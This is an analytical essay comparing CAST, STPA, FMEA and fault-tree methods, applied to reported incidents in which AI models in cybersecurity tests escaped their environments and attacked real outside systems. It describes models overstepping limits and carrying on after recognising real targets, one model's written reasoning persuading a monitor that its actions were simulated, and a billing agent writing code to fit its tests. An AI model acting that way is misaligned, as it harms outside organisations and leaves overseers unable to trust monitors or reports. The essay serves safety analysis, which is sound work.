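CAST, Leveson's method for investigating accidents, explains one loss that has already happened, whereas STPA has to consider everything that could go wrong. ecosyste.ms' *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)*, a summary of her CAST handbook, divides the work into five steps. The investigator collects the facts, maps the controls that existed, and examines why each controller acted as it did. The investigator then looks for weaknesses across the whole structure, such as poor communication, and recommends changes. The words "should have" in an analysis are a warning sign that the investigator is judging people by what became known later.

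MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* works through the crash of a Comair flight at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006. Nothing on the aircraft had failed, but the crew took off from the wrong runway, which was too short. Construction had changed the route to the correct runway, and the crew's chart didn't show the change. The airline had received a notice about local conditions by fax but left it out of the flight papers because it expected the airport's broadcast to include such notices. The controllers had left some of them out. The runway was unlit, but the crew didn't take this as a warning because they believed that lights were out all over the airport.

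Anthropic's incidents have both of these features. Two organisations relied on a safeguard that neither had checked properly, and a controller explained away signs that it was in the wrong place. Huo (2026), discussing the Meta case on the radio, attributed it to "basically human error". CAST treats human error as a symptom, so an investigator would then ask why the error was easy to make and hard to notice.

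### The misconfiguration as an FMEA row

An analyst listing the parts of a test environment for FMEA would almost certainly include its isolation from the internet. The effect column is the difficult one to fill in. The ratings below are invented.

| Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access is open | The model looks up answers and scores too high | 3 | 3 | 9 | 81 |
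| Internet access is open | The model attacks a real company | 9 | 3 | 9 | 243 |

The first row would have seemed reasonable before July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) concedes that a test containing only fictional targets may appear low-risk. The high detection rating is fair in both rows, because the earliest incident happened in January and Anthropic began looking only in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything either.

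To write the second row, the analyst has to ask what a model would do with the access, and the form doesn't prompt that question. But either row leads to the same remedy of checking the isolation before each test. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, so the simplest method would have been enough for them, provided somebody acted on a row with a score of 81. But this remedy would not have involved examining the models' conduct, and the same models would later have worked in environments without isolation.

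### A fault tree for both causes

A fault tree can include the conduct from the start.

```
      Model enters an outsider's system during a test
                              |
                             AND
         _____________________|_____________________
        |                     |                     |
  Internet access       Model attacks          Nobody stops
  is open               systems outside        the run
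                        the exercise
```

The event in the right-hand box was close to certain. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and the tree makes that weakness easy to see.

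The middle box, the chance that a model attacks an outsider given open access, is harder to fill in. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and six of them, or about one in 23,500, led to intrusions. The chance given open access can't be calculated from this because Anthropic has not published how many of the runs actually had access. A later simulation comes closer to the right figure. Anthropic gave models an exercise that had no solution within its limits, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with rates of 22% for Opus 4.7 and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably too high for ordinary tests, but the gap between Mythos 5 and the others is large.

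The three boxes are also not independent. The prompt's false statement about internet access gave the models a reason to treat whatever they reached as part of the exercise. A model can also cause the event in the first box itself, as OpenAI's models did when they escaped an environment that was supposed to be sealed. In another of Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary of its test environment in 59% of runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in none. For a model like Mythos 5, the tree needs an OR gate under the first box, with the model's own conduct as one input.

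A monitor in the third box can also depend on the second. Anthropic ran an existing monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning everywhere would not solve the problem, because the monitor caught the research model only through what that model wrote about the harm it had done.

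The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the incidents as a problem in the supply chain for tests, not four independent model failures. A fault tree supports the supply-chain explanation, since one partner's environments are a common cause across several companies. But the models' conduct also affected how much harm followed. Gemini, by Google's account, stopped when it recognised a real company, while Opus 4.7 recognised one and carried on. The tests differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence about which model is safer.

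### The control structure

In an STPA of the tests, the unsafe action would be "the model attacks a system when that system belongs to an outsider". That description covers all four incidents, whatever the model believed. A CAST investigator would then set out what each controller believed and what could have corrected those beliefs.

| Controller | Belief | What could have corrected it |
|---|---|---|
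| Anthropic's testers | The environment was sealed | A check of every network path before the test, and live alerts |
| Irregular | Unaware that access was open | The same check, and a closer review of network logs |
| The model | The systems it reached belonged to the exercise | Signs that they were real, and a list of permitted targets |

Anthropic's first explanation went roughly this far. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models had been misinformed and had, arguably reasonably, mistaken real systems for simulated ones. On this account, the cause in STPA's terms was a flawed process model. By September, Anthropic had concluded that it should not have made strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they said they believed.

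The paper's conclusion changed after experiments in which the researchers restarted the models from points in the incident transcripts, altered the evidence the models saw, and counted what the models did next.

When fresh copies of Mythos 5 were shown the responses from outside systems one at a time, they judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment for about 1% of its actions. In replays, stronger evidence that the target was real, given just before the model committed to its plan, made it more likely to note that possibility (88% of replays, up from about 11%), but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at around 45%. Only a flat statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from taking that route. A false belief therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the way the model chose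 its actions (its control algorithm) was also at fault.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified the company as real but acted as if it had permission. Adding proof that the company was real only reduced how often it engaged the system from 69% of replays to 67%. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining engagement was harmless reading. A direct note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

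The research model stopped by itself, but this is less encouraging than it looked in July. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It always stopped when the researchers inserted into its reasoning a statement that the target was real.

Each of these causes fits under one of STPA's headings, but an analyst couldn't have used the headings to work out which cause applied to which model. CAST could even have encouraged the July reading, because its investigators start from the assumption that nobody comes to work to do a bad job. That assumption is sensible for pilots but unproven for a trained model. Interviews are also less reliable with models. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when the question was described as a private note. However, investigators can put a model back in nearly the same situation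 with better information and count what it does over a hundred attempts, which is impossible with a pilot who died in an accident.

The control structure also highlights a command that didn't work. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to quit its exercise when it lost its target, but a second misconfiguration, in Anthropic's own software, kept the run going, and the model tried to quit seven more times. When Anthropic offered the research model a way to quit without penalty, the model quit in every replay within four turns of losing its target.

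The people who decide which model to release are higher up the structure. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with tasks that reward a model for accepting failure when it meets a legitimate obstacle and one without them. It released the version without them. Employees had found that version more usable, and its alignment scores were only slightly worse. Anthropic now considers leaving those tasks out a mistake. An FMEA of the test environment would have no row for this decision. In a letter about the Meta incident, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) raised a question one level higher, about who authorises weaker safeguards during tests.

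### Remedies

Each method leads most directly to different remedies, and Anthropic announced a version of nearly all of them.

| Remedy | Most direct source | Anthropic's version |
|---|---|---|
| Seal the environment and check it | FMEA | Stronger isolation, verified before every test |
| Stop a run that leaves the exercise | Fault tree | A live monitor that blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person |
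| Don't set impossible tasks | Fault tree | Partners confirm that a solution exists |
| Give limits as instructions | Control structure | Prompts state permitted targets, actions and network boundaries |
| Give the model a working way to quit | Control structure | No separate item in its practices for partners |
| Don't let the model's account decide what a monitor concludes | Fault tree and control structure | Work to make monitors harder to persuade |
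| Reward stopping at obstacles | Control structure that includes training | More training tasks of this kind |

Anthropic wants partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". This is a good change because it is much harder to write a false instruction than a false description. But Anthropic's experiments suggest that the instruction's effect may fade. A reminder of the permitted targets stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. In a run of more than a thousand actions, an instruction given once at the start needs something outside the model to back it up.

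Partners must also have the model under test try to escape from the environment beforehand, under close supervision and with no internet connection. None of the three analyses leads directly to this requirement. The test uses the model's ability to search for escape routes that an analyst might not think of.

### Foresight and hindsight

An analyst could have found most of the operational faults before January without a theory of how the model thinks. These are ordinary findings: nobody had checked the isolation or tested the quit command, there was no live monitoring, and the prompt stated no limits.

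An analyst could also have identified the dangerous combination of conditions before the incidents. Anthropic admits that it had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its limits. A context table with four yes-or-no columns would have included this case: whether access is open, whether the task can be solved, whether the prompt states the limits, and whether the systems look real. One of the table's 16 rows closely matches these incidents. The analyst could have ordered a simulated test of that row without predicting the result, and Mythos 5 would very probably have done badly in it. However, those four columns are much easier to choose now that the incidents have happened.

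Anthropic had described milder forms of both the biased reasoning and the recklessness in reports on earlier models. Shell had comparable warnings before the Moerdijk explosion. Leveson notes that the changed catalyst had already led to similar incidents at other plants, though without an explosion. In both cases, anticipating the incident required someone to ask what a known tendency could do in a new setting.

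Other findings depended on the incidents and the experiments that followed. Nobody would have predicted from a control diagram that better evidence would change what Mythos 5 said but hardly affect what it did, or that its reasoning would persuade a monitor. Even with the training records, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause of the biased reasoning.

The organisational causes of the incidents, which CAST is best at explaining, are still the least documented. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular but does not explain what each side thought the other had arranged, or why that seemed reasonable. MIT's list of CAST and STPA studies includes one on another organisational problem, the welfare of sailors during long ship overhauls. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed with Anthropic to investigate the incidents,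 and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. Its investigators can therefore ask the people involved about the misunderstanding, at least on Anthropic's side.

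## How much the methods find and what a safety case may claim

Analysts who apply these methods to a past incident already know what to look for, so a fair comparison needs analysts without that knowledge. Leveson relies mainly on a trial at a real fertiliser plant, published by Jamal and colleagues in 2022, which met that condition.

### The fertiliser plant

The trial concerned the plant's carbon dioxide removal section, which had both automatic and human controls. Before it went into operation, a HAZOP team searched it for deviations from the intended design, such as a pipe with no flow. Facilitators with decades of experience led the work, independent reviewers checked it, and the team produced 436 actions. A hydrogen fire later broke out, partly because the team had overlooked the need to cut off a supply of seal gas when a reactor called the methanator shut down.

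A separate team then did an STPA of the same system. Its members did not know about the fire and could use only information from before the system began operating. The team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, had less than half the time and knew the plant less well, although it could ask questions. According to Leveson, only the STPA team anticipated the causes of the fire and the corrections needed.

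The trial is good evidence that STPA can find something competent engineers missed. It is weaker evidence that STPA generally finds more than HAZOP, because the STPA came after an incident that the HAZOP was known to have missed, so STPA could not do worse on that incident. At some other plant, a HAZOP may have prevented a fire that an STPA team would have overlooked, but there would be no fire to draw researchers to that plant.

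The trial's authors appear to include John Thomas, co-author of the STPA handbook, though the reference list in Leveson's paper scrambles their names. This tie to STPA doesn't make the result wrong, since the analysts did not know about the fire. But someone who did know had to judge whether their findings matched the fire, and an outsider would have been a better choice.

The trial did not include FMEA or fault trees, so it can't show how STPA compares with either. But one item on Leveson's list of what the HAZOP handled poorly, an automatic trip that works in every case except one, resembles the billing agent. The STPA team could ask how the plant's automatic controls were supposed to work, whereas nobody at the billing company could get a comparable answer about the agent.

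### Trials against FMEA and fault trees

Leveson criticizes most published comparisons of STPA and HAZOP. She says the HAZOP teams are usually experts, while the STPA teams are often new to their method and apply it badly. She adds that the systems analyzed are often very simple and that the studies have other design weaknesses.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, avoided the first problem by using only novices. They divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, one on each of three systems: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and a collision warning system for aircraft. The students had two hours of training in each method and then up to two hours to list safety requirements for the software.

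| Average for each method | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all the requirements listed | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of the types of requirement covered | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Minutes taken | 88 | 94 | 116 |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first row "recall", which usually means the share of real problems that a search finds. But they divided the number of requirements from each method by the total from all three, so the row adds up to 100%. If every group had listed the same ten requirements, each method would have scored 33%. A group could also raise its score by listing trivial requirements, because nobody compared the lists with faults known to exist.

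STPA groups listed about 36% more requirements than FMEA groups but took 23% longer, so they listed only about 10% more per minute. The difference in the share of requirements was statistically significant, but the students worked in groups, so the result is based on nine group reports, three for each method.

The second row may favour STPA slightly, because the experimenters took some of their types from Leveson's own classification of control flaws. One of the three people who piloted the experiment was also developing STPA software. Even so, the STPA groups missed about three in ten types, and their lead over FMEA was small. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

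Leveson writes that STPA has cost less than standard techniques in comparisons from other industries, particularly once analysts have training and experience. The Stuttgart students had little training or experience, so their times are consistent with her claim. A company trying STPA for the first time is probably more like the students than like experienced analysts.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also summarise an earlier study in which Leveson and colleagues compared STPA with aviation's standard assessment process, which includes both FMEA and fault trees, on an aircraft's wheel brakes. STPA identified hazards that the standard process had missed, especially ones involving software, human factors and operations. This comparison is more relevant here than the fertiliser trial, but Leveson is the inventor of STPA.

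Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2019) reported a less favourable result in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*. They applied both methods to the same forward collision avoidance system and concluded that the two deliver similar results. They took the STPA results from a previous study, apparently the one in which Sulaman and colleagues identified 14 inadequate control commands or events in the first step. If the people doing the FMEA knew those results, they already knew some of what to look for, which would make the methods look more alike than they are.

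STPA's advantage over FMEA on ordinary engineered software therefore seems real but modest, and it may depend on who does the analysis. The evidence against fault trees is even weaker. The students may have scored low with them partly because a fault tree traces the causes of one unwanted event, while the experiment gave higher scores for longer lists.

### A product with a trained model

*Beyond the ML Model* comes closer to a learned disposition. Shalaleh Rismani and her co-authors applied FMEA and STPA to the preparation of a text-to-image product's training data, the combination of its image model with filters, and the product's use by artists. They drew on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with 8 people who develop or evaluate such models. Rismani led all six analyses and spent about 10 to 12 hours on each.

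For the training data, the FMEA produced 22 failure modes and the STPA produced 22 unsafe control actions. For the combined product, the FMEA produced 14 and the STPA 16. These similar totals are weak evidence of which method is better, because failure modes and unsafe control actions are different units, and an analyst can raise either count by dividing the items more finely.

With both methods, the analysts found that a filter meant to remove non-English text might also remove new English words. New words often come from marginalised groups, so the tool could serve artists from those groups less well. Only the STPA included a scenario in which a team sends the filtering requirements too late for the product developers to use them.

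That extra finding partly reflects what each analysis started with. The FMEA began with six filtering steps, while the STPA diagram included two teams of people. If the FMEA had contained a step called "agree the filtering requirements", late delivery would have been an obvious failure mode. STPA still has some advantage, because an analyst who has to draw the controllers is more likely to include the teams. But that is a smaller advantage than finding something an FMEA cannot represent. One person also led both analyses, so ideas from one could easily have entered the other. The paper presents the work only as a proof of concept.

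One failure in the FMEA was a tendency to make good images only for prompts about the concepts of a dominant social group, which a model could acquire in training. This may be an uneven capability more than a disposition, but it is a failure that doesn't require a broken part. Rismani and her co-authors say they followed the FMEA procedure and did not take failures from the literature, but they acknowledge that researchers had already discussed many of the failures in the FMEA. The example therefore doesn't show that FMEA would reveal an unfamiliar tendency.

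Two related studies add little to the comparison. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) reports interviews with 30 machine-learning practitioners at six companies. The interviewers explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a surgical technique for STPA, and asked for first impressions, but nobody carried out an analysis. Later work by Rismani and colleagues on three AI projects used only STPA.

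### Two analyses of agents inside an AI company

Carlucci and colleagues represent an AI developer with just three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the coding agent. The company's code is at the bottom of the diagram. The analysis derives 22 unsafe control actions from seven control actions.

One of these is that the safety team shuts down the agent too late, after it has produced harmful output. Carlucci and colleagues give two possible reasons. The team may see the problem but have to wait for the company's decision procedure, or the warning may reach the team late. A developer can deal with both without knowing why the agent misbehaved. It could let whoever is on duty stop the agent without asking first, and run drills to measure the time from warning to shutdown.

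This finding is useful, but other methods could include it too. A fault tree could contain "shutdown arrives too late", and an FMEA of the shutdown procedure could list it as a failure mode. Carlucci and colleagues ruled out both methods without trying either on the same system. They have better grounds for saying that tests of the model alone would not have produced their findings, since no such test measures how long managers take to decide.

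The agent's own tendencies receive less attention. One type of cause in the analysis is a "completion bias", in which the agent's learned policy prioritizes finishing a task over obeying stop signals or waiting for full information. So an STPA table can include a learned disposition, but this one links the bias mainly to timing, such as starting work before the instructions are complete or continuing after the engineer has cancelled the task.

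The unsafe action in the table most like the billing agent's is writing code that contains security flaws or other harmful content. The table links this action to only one type of cause, excessive trust based on good past performance. Using the table as a checklist for the billing agent would therefore give an analyst a reason to examine the reviewer, but not to ask what the training had rewarded.

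In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Simon Mylius used STPA to look for causes of harm that a published safety case sketch had left out. The sketch concerns an agent that helps with research inside an AI company. The analysis lists six losses and refers to 18 hazards, then traces one hazard and four unsafe actions to their causes as an illustration.

In one scenario, the responsible team detects a serious security incident but delays shutting down the agent because the company is under pressure to complete important research. The team believes closer monitoring will be enough. The security staff don't have the authority to overrule the research leaders, and the decision-makers underestimate the harm the incident could cause. A faster approval procedure might fix the delay that Carlucci and colleagues describe, but it would not help here, because the people who could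 stop the agent have chosen to let it run. The company would have to give somebody outside the research team the power to stop the agent.

Mylius makes fairly modest claims about what the exercise proves. The sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so finding gaps in it is not a demanding test, and he accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. He also discusses objections that STPA is slow, expensive and subjective, and that AI companies lack people who know how to use it. He recommends that a company start with one threat, record what the work costs, and compare the results with those of its current methods.

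His main evidence about how much work the analysis takes is a Google pilot on the reliability of its services. Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months, and Google judged that the same analysis, done earlier, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but Google made that judgement in hindsight, and John Thomas co-wrote the report.

### A trial on one learned disposition

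None of these studies applies FMEA, a fault tree and STPA to the same learned disposition. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner used all three methods, but on conventional control systems. *Beyond the ML Model* used two methods on a product containing a trained model, but focused on filters, teams and the product's functions. The two analyses of agents inside AI companies used neither FMEA nor fault trees.

A suitable trial should not be very difficult to arrange. Researchers already know how to train a disposition into a model on purpose, as Betley and colleagues did with insecure code. They could give such an agent to some teams and an ordinary agent to others, without telling any team which it had. Three sets of teams would each use one of the methods, and a fourth would have the same amount of time but no prescribed method. Without the fourth set, any benefit the trial found might come only from spending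 two days thinking about an agent.

A better measure than the number of rows is whether a team asks for a test that would reveal the disposition, and how many useless tests it asks for. The teams with the ordinary agent are there to show how often a method leads people to suspect a disposition that doesn't exist.

Half the teams using each method in the trial could include somebody who knows how training affects models. At the billing company, the analysis improved each time somebody knew about reward hacking, whichever method the analyst used. If the trial gave the same result, a company with a limited budget should spend it on that expertise before worrying much about which method to use.

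### From losses to evidence

A developer that completes an STPA still has to turn it into an argument that the system is safe enough. Mylius describes a chain that runs from the claim that the system is safe in a particular context down through the losses, hazards, control actions, unsafe actions and loss scenarios to the evidence. The table applies the chain to the billing agent and adds an example of what could be missing at each level.

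| Level | Billing example | What might be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The agent is safe enough to maintain the billing software | Its use on other software |
| Loss | The company prevents wrong charges | Leaks of customer records |
| Hazard | Live billing code meets its requirement | Invoices for purchases nobody made |
| Control action | The agent marks changes complete safely | Editing the tests |
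| Unsafe action | The agent doesn't mark a change complete when required behaviour is missing | Editing code after the reviewer has approved it |
| Loss scenario | The agent doesn't write code to fit the visible tests | A habit nobody has heard of |
| Evidence | Checks of real bills | Conditions the checks left out |

The chain makes the safety case easier to maintain. If the company gives the agent a new tool, an analyst can find the control actions it affects and trace them to the claims that may no longer hold. A reviewer can also pick any safeguard and see which loss it is supposed to prevent.

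The chain covers only the items that somebody listed, so Mylius is too optimistic in saying that this pattern can build confidence that the safety case has missed no causes.

An analysis can also miss many routes to harm even when each step looks nearly complete. It includes a route only if the analyst has listed its loss, hazard, control action, unsafe action and scenario. If each of those five lists were 90% complete and the gaps were independent, the analysis would contain $0.9^5$, or about 59%, of the routes. Nobody knows the real percentages, and the gaps are unlikely to be independent.

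An empty cell is easier to notice than a missing row, because any reader can see the blank and ask about it. Carlucci and colleagues, for example, left the whole column for wrong duration blank. Yet one of their control actions is to replace the agent's output with a response from a trusted model, and stopping that too soon would clearly be unsafe if the agent was still producing harmful output.

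Feakins and colleagues warn against "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what a company has already decided. Their example supports a claim of no catastrophic impact with arguments about two hazardous events, deceptive alignment and help with weapons of mass destruction. They offer it only as an illustration and acknowledge it is unclear which events the developer of a frontier model should list.

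Leveson has a similar worry about proving a system safe after engineers have designed it, because changes are by then so expensive that there is strong pressure not to find serious problems. She cites the inquiry into the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan, which found that the safety work had concentrated on showing that the aircraft was safe instead of looking for features that might make it unsafe. A company could fill in an STPA with the same aim. A long analysis that had led to no changes in the system would be one warning sign.

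### When analysts produce different lists

Two competent analysts can produce different lists from the same information, as Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge about their own work. Analysts have to decide what belongs to the system, who counts as a controller and which scenarios to group together. With STPA, they still make these judgements, but they write them down so that others can question them.

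The analyses by Mylius and by Carlucci and colleagues show how much hazard lists can differ. Both concern an agent working inside an AI company and both name six losses, but Mylius lists 18 hazards and Carlucci and colleagues list eight. The hazards also differ in kind: one in Mylius's list is that the agent sends sensitive data outside the company, while one in the other list is that the safeguards don't match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy. Some of the difference comes from the scope of the two studies, so it can't be used to measure how much analysts disagree.

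A company can use such disagreement to estimate how many scenarios were missed if it asks two analysts to work separately. Suppose one analyst finds 20 scenarios for the billing agent, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second analyst found half of the first one's scenarios. If the second analyst also found about half of all scenarios, there are about 30 in total. Together the two found 25, so about five are missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some fish and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

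The estimate assumes that the analysts work independently and that every scenario is equally easy to find, neither of which is safe to assume. If both analysts took the same course, they will tend to find the same things, and the estimate will be too low. A disposition that neither has heard of won't affect the overlap. A large overlap is therefore only weak evidence that the list is complete, though a small one is still a clear sign that it is unfinished.

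Language models can make the lists much longer. Carlucci and colleagues had one write about 250 loss scenarios, checked them, and then had a separate instance sort them into about 30 types. They warn that using a model this way can skew which scenarios analysts consider, and they describe the results as candidates, not a complete list. Mylius expects STPA's small, well-defined steps to make it more practical to give such work to language models. But he cites researchers who think using these models to write safety arguments should count as experimental until there is evidence that it works.

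Two instances of the same model are a poor substitute for two independent analysts, just as they are for two independent reviewers. The billing company should be especially wary of using the agent's own model to list the ways the agent might misbehave, and a person should add entries to the list before seeing what any model wrote.

### Wording the claim

A safety case also needs some idea of how likely harm is, which an STPA table doesn't include. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately leave their hazards unranked because they think estimates based only on public documents would look more reliable than they are. A developer can estimate likelihood from its own records, but it has to collect them for that purpose.

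Suppose a manager at the billing company writes:

> We used STPA to identify every way the coding agent could cause wrong charges. All of them are under control, so the agent is safe.

No analysis can support the word "every". A reader also can't tell from the claim whether anyone tested the safeguards or how often wrong charges might still occur.

The company could gather better evidence by hiding its tests from the agent. It could then choose 300 of the agent's hard changes at random, after the agent has finished them, and have the accountant check each one. If the accountant finds none that the agent wrote to fit particular test customers, the true rate could still be above zero. But if the rate were 1%, the chance of finding none among 300 would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. The company can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, or fewer than five of the 500 hard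 changes the agent makes in a year.

The manager could then write:

> Two analysts used STPA to examine the four actions the agent can take in the billing system. We have tested a safeguard for every scenario they listed. The accountant checked 300 randomly chosen hard changes, with the tests hidden from the agent, and found none written to fit test customers. We are 95% confident that the rate of such changes is below 1% under these conditions. We have not shown that the list of scenarios is complete or that the agent has no other harmful tendencies. We will review the analysis whenever the model, its instructions, its tools or the tests change.

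This version is less comforting, but a regulator could ask for the record behind each statement in it.

The accountant's results can also support a claim that doesn't depend on the list of scenarios, because the accountant calculates what customers should pay and so finds wrong charges whatever caused them. The company can report how many of the 300 changes would have produced any wrong charge. That count includes the effects of dispositions nobody has thought of, provided they appear in ordinary work. The check would probably miss a disposition that depends on a rare trigger, such as the phrase in Betley and colleagues' experiment.
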